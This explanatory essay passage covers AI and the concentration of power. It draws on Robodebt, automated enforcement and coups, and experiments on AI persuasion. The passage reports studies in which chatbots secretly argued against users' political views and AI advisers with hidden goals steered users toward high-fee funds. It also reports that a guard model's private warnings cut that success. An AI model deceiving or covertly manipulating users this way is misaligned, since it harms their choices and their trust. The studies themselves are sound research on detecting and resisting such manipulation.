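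Australia's Robodebt scheme went further in removing officials from enforcement. From 2016 the government used averaged income data to calculate that welfare recipients had been overpaid, and it demanded the money back without officials properly checking each debt. It pursued more than 400,000 people before abandoning the method in late 2019, after a legal challenge, and it later repaid them. The software did simple arithmetic and was not AI in the modern sense. The courts eventually protected people, but this took years, and many paid debts they didn't owe in the meantime. A personal AI assistant could have helped by finding old payslips and disputing the sums.

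A personal AI assistant would be little help against physical force. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police can refuse orders, and that a government must avoid angering the people they come from. In November 1989, East German border guards faced with huge crowds opened the Berlin Wall's crossings instead of shooting. Suppose an illegal order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The order would be carried out about 35% of the time. If AI cut the number of officials needed to two, that would rise to 81%.

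Drago and Laine expect automated armies to make coups easier because they need fewer people's agreement, but they note that software could also make coups harder by restricting what an army can do. They are unsure which effect would be stronger. Such a restriction protects citizens only if the government can't quietly remove it, so someone outside the government would have to be able to inspect the system.

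### Two experiments on persuasion

A government that still needs votes, or a company that still needs customers, could use AI to change what people want. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI does this. Volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, either an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best could win up to £1,000.

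| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

In a separate test, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

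AI's advantage over coached debaters in persuading people seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

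Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic way to influence a population. In the experiment, 3,160 people used a purpose-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero on that measure, though a more sensitive scale detected a small shift. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

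The results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited people who had agreed to discuss a policy. Velez and colleagues had to wait for a chance to raise basic income, and 40% of the people in the secret group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Those who did usually saw a couple of sentences about it in a conversation on another subject. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

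A determined company might have a larger effect, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and their users knew they were in a study. But they chose basic income because few people hold firm views on it, so they would expect a smaller effect in a heated election. Even a one-point shift among users could matter in a close election, although it would move the total by only half a point if half the voters used the chatbot.

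Chatbots have few chances to secretly persuade people about politics, mainly because people seldom discuss politics with them. This obstacle hardly applies to shopping. Someone who asks an assistant for headphones is asking for a recommendation, so a biased supplier has a chance to influence the choice every time. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is therefore more reassuring about elections than about purchases.

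Hackenburg and colleagues identify two ways that persuasive AI could concentrate power. Wealthy organisations could get better systems or use them more. Even if everyone had the same system, its supplier could decide which positions it argued for. They also suggest that if persuasion became cheap, small charities and campaigners could compete with richer rivals.

### Whether an assistant could shield its user

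A simple warning helps people resist political persuasion by chatbots. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning, given to some participants, that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present facts selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the chatbots' effect on people's views by about 48% and had no significant effect on their trust in AI generally. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference, so an assistant might not have to work out what another chatbot is arguing for before warning its user.

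In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested whether one AI system could protect people from another. They had 120 people make decisions, such as which investment fund to choose, with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee, and achieved it 65.4% of the time. When a second AI system watched the conversation and sent the user private warnings, that fell to 30.4%.

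The second system was a weaker model than the adviser. In simulated conversations, even guards much less capable than the manipulator reduced its success by an average of 21 points. Spotting manipulation therefore seems to take less ability than carrying it out, which matters for people who can't match an institution's spending.

The guard also made people too suspicious. When the adviser was honest, warnings reduced the share of users who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. If one conversation in 20 were manipulative, the guard would prevent about 18 bad decisions and about 82 good ones in every 1,000 conversations. If both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the guard would do more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations were manipulative. This estimate somewhat overstates the harm, because some users who rejected an honest request found a safer way to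 do the same thing. An assistant could also limit its warnings to conversations with salespeople.

None of this works if the assistant itself is persuading the user, as it was in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The user would then need a guard, from a different supplier, that could read her conversations with the assistant, and she would have to trust that supplier with them.

### A state that empowers its citizens

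Kulveit wants a state that empowers citizens, alongside personal assistants, and there is a good case for such a state. Only a state can tax AI companies, guarantee everyone an income or limit what the police may automate. But a state also has stronger surveillance than any other institution, and the only legal army.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using the state to repair the economy makes everyone depend more on the state, just as its own reasons to serve people weaken. A government that drives a critic abroad loses $10,000 a year if she was paying that much in tax, but saves $30,000 a year if she was living on a public payment of that amount. It could also threaten to stop the payment, a power it didn't have over her when she earned a wage.

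The danger depends partly on how people get the money. If the $30,000 came from shares she owned, ministers couldn't stop it by changing the budget. They would have to tax or seize the shares, which would be more visible, and she could challenge it in court. But many people would sell shares they were free to sell, and a rule against selling would again give the state some control.

Without a strong state, no institution would match the power of the companies that own the most capable AI. Carvalho recommends competition policy to keep these companies from becoming so powerful, along with changes to political institutions. In his worst case, companies and security agencies merge into one bloc, and neither can check the other. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely and bring institutions closer to ordinary people. They also want stronger defences against AI catastrophes, because fear of these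 is a common argument for central control of AI.

Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it had oil, which suggests that timing matters. Citizens who want limits on automated policing or a legal right to an income would probably get better terms while employers and governments still need them. To judge how long that will last, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP that goes to AI and how many major corporate decisions AI makes.

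A country could also choose to keep its institutions dependent on people. Medicare does this on a small scale by requiring a human clinician to review every denial in its new programme, and a similar law could require a human officer to approve each arrest. Such rules cost money and slow decisions down. They would be hardest to keep in the armed forces, because a government that insisted on human soldiers might face a rival that had replaced its soldiers with AI.
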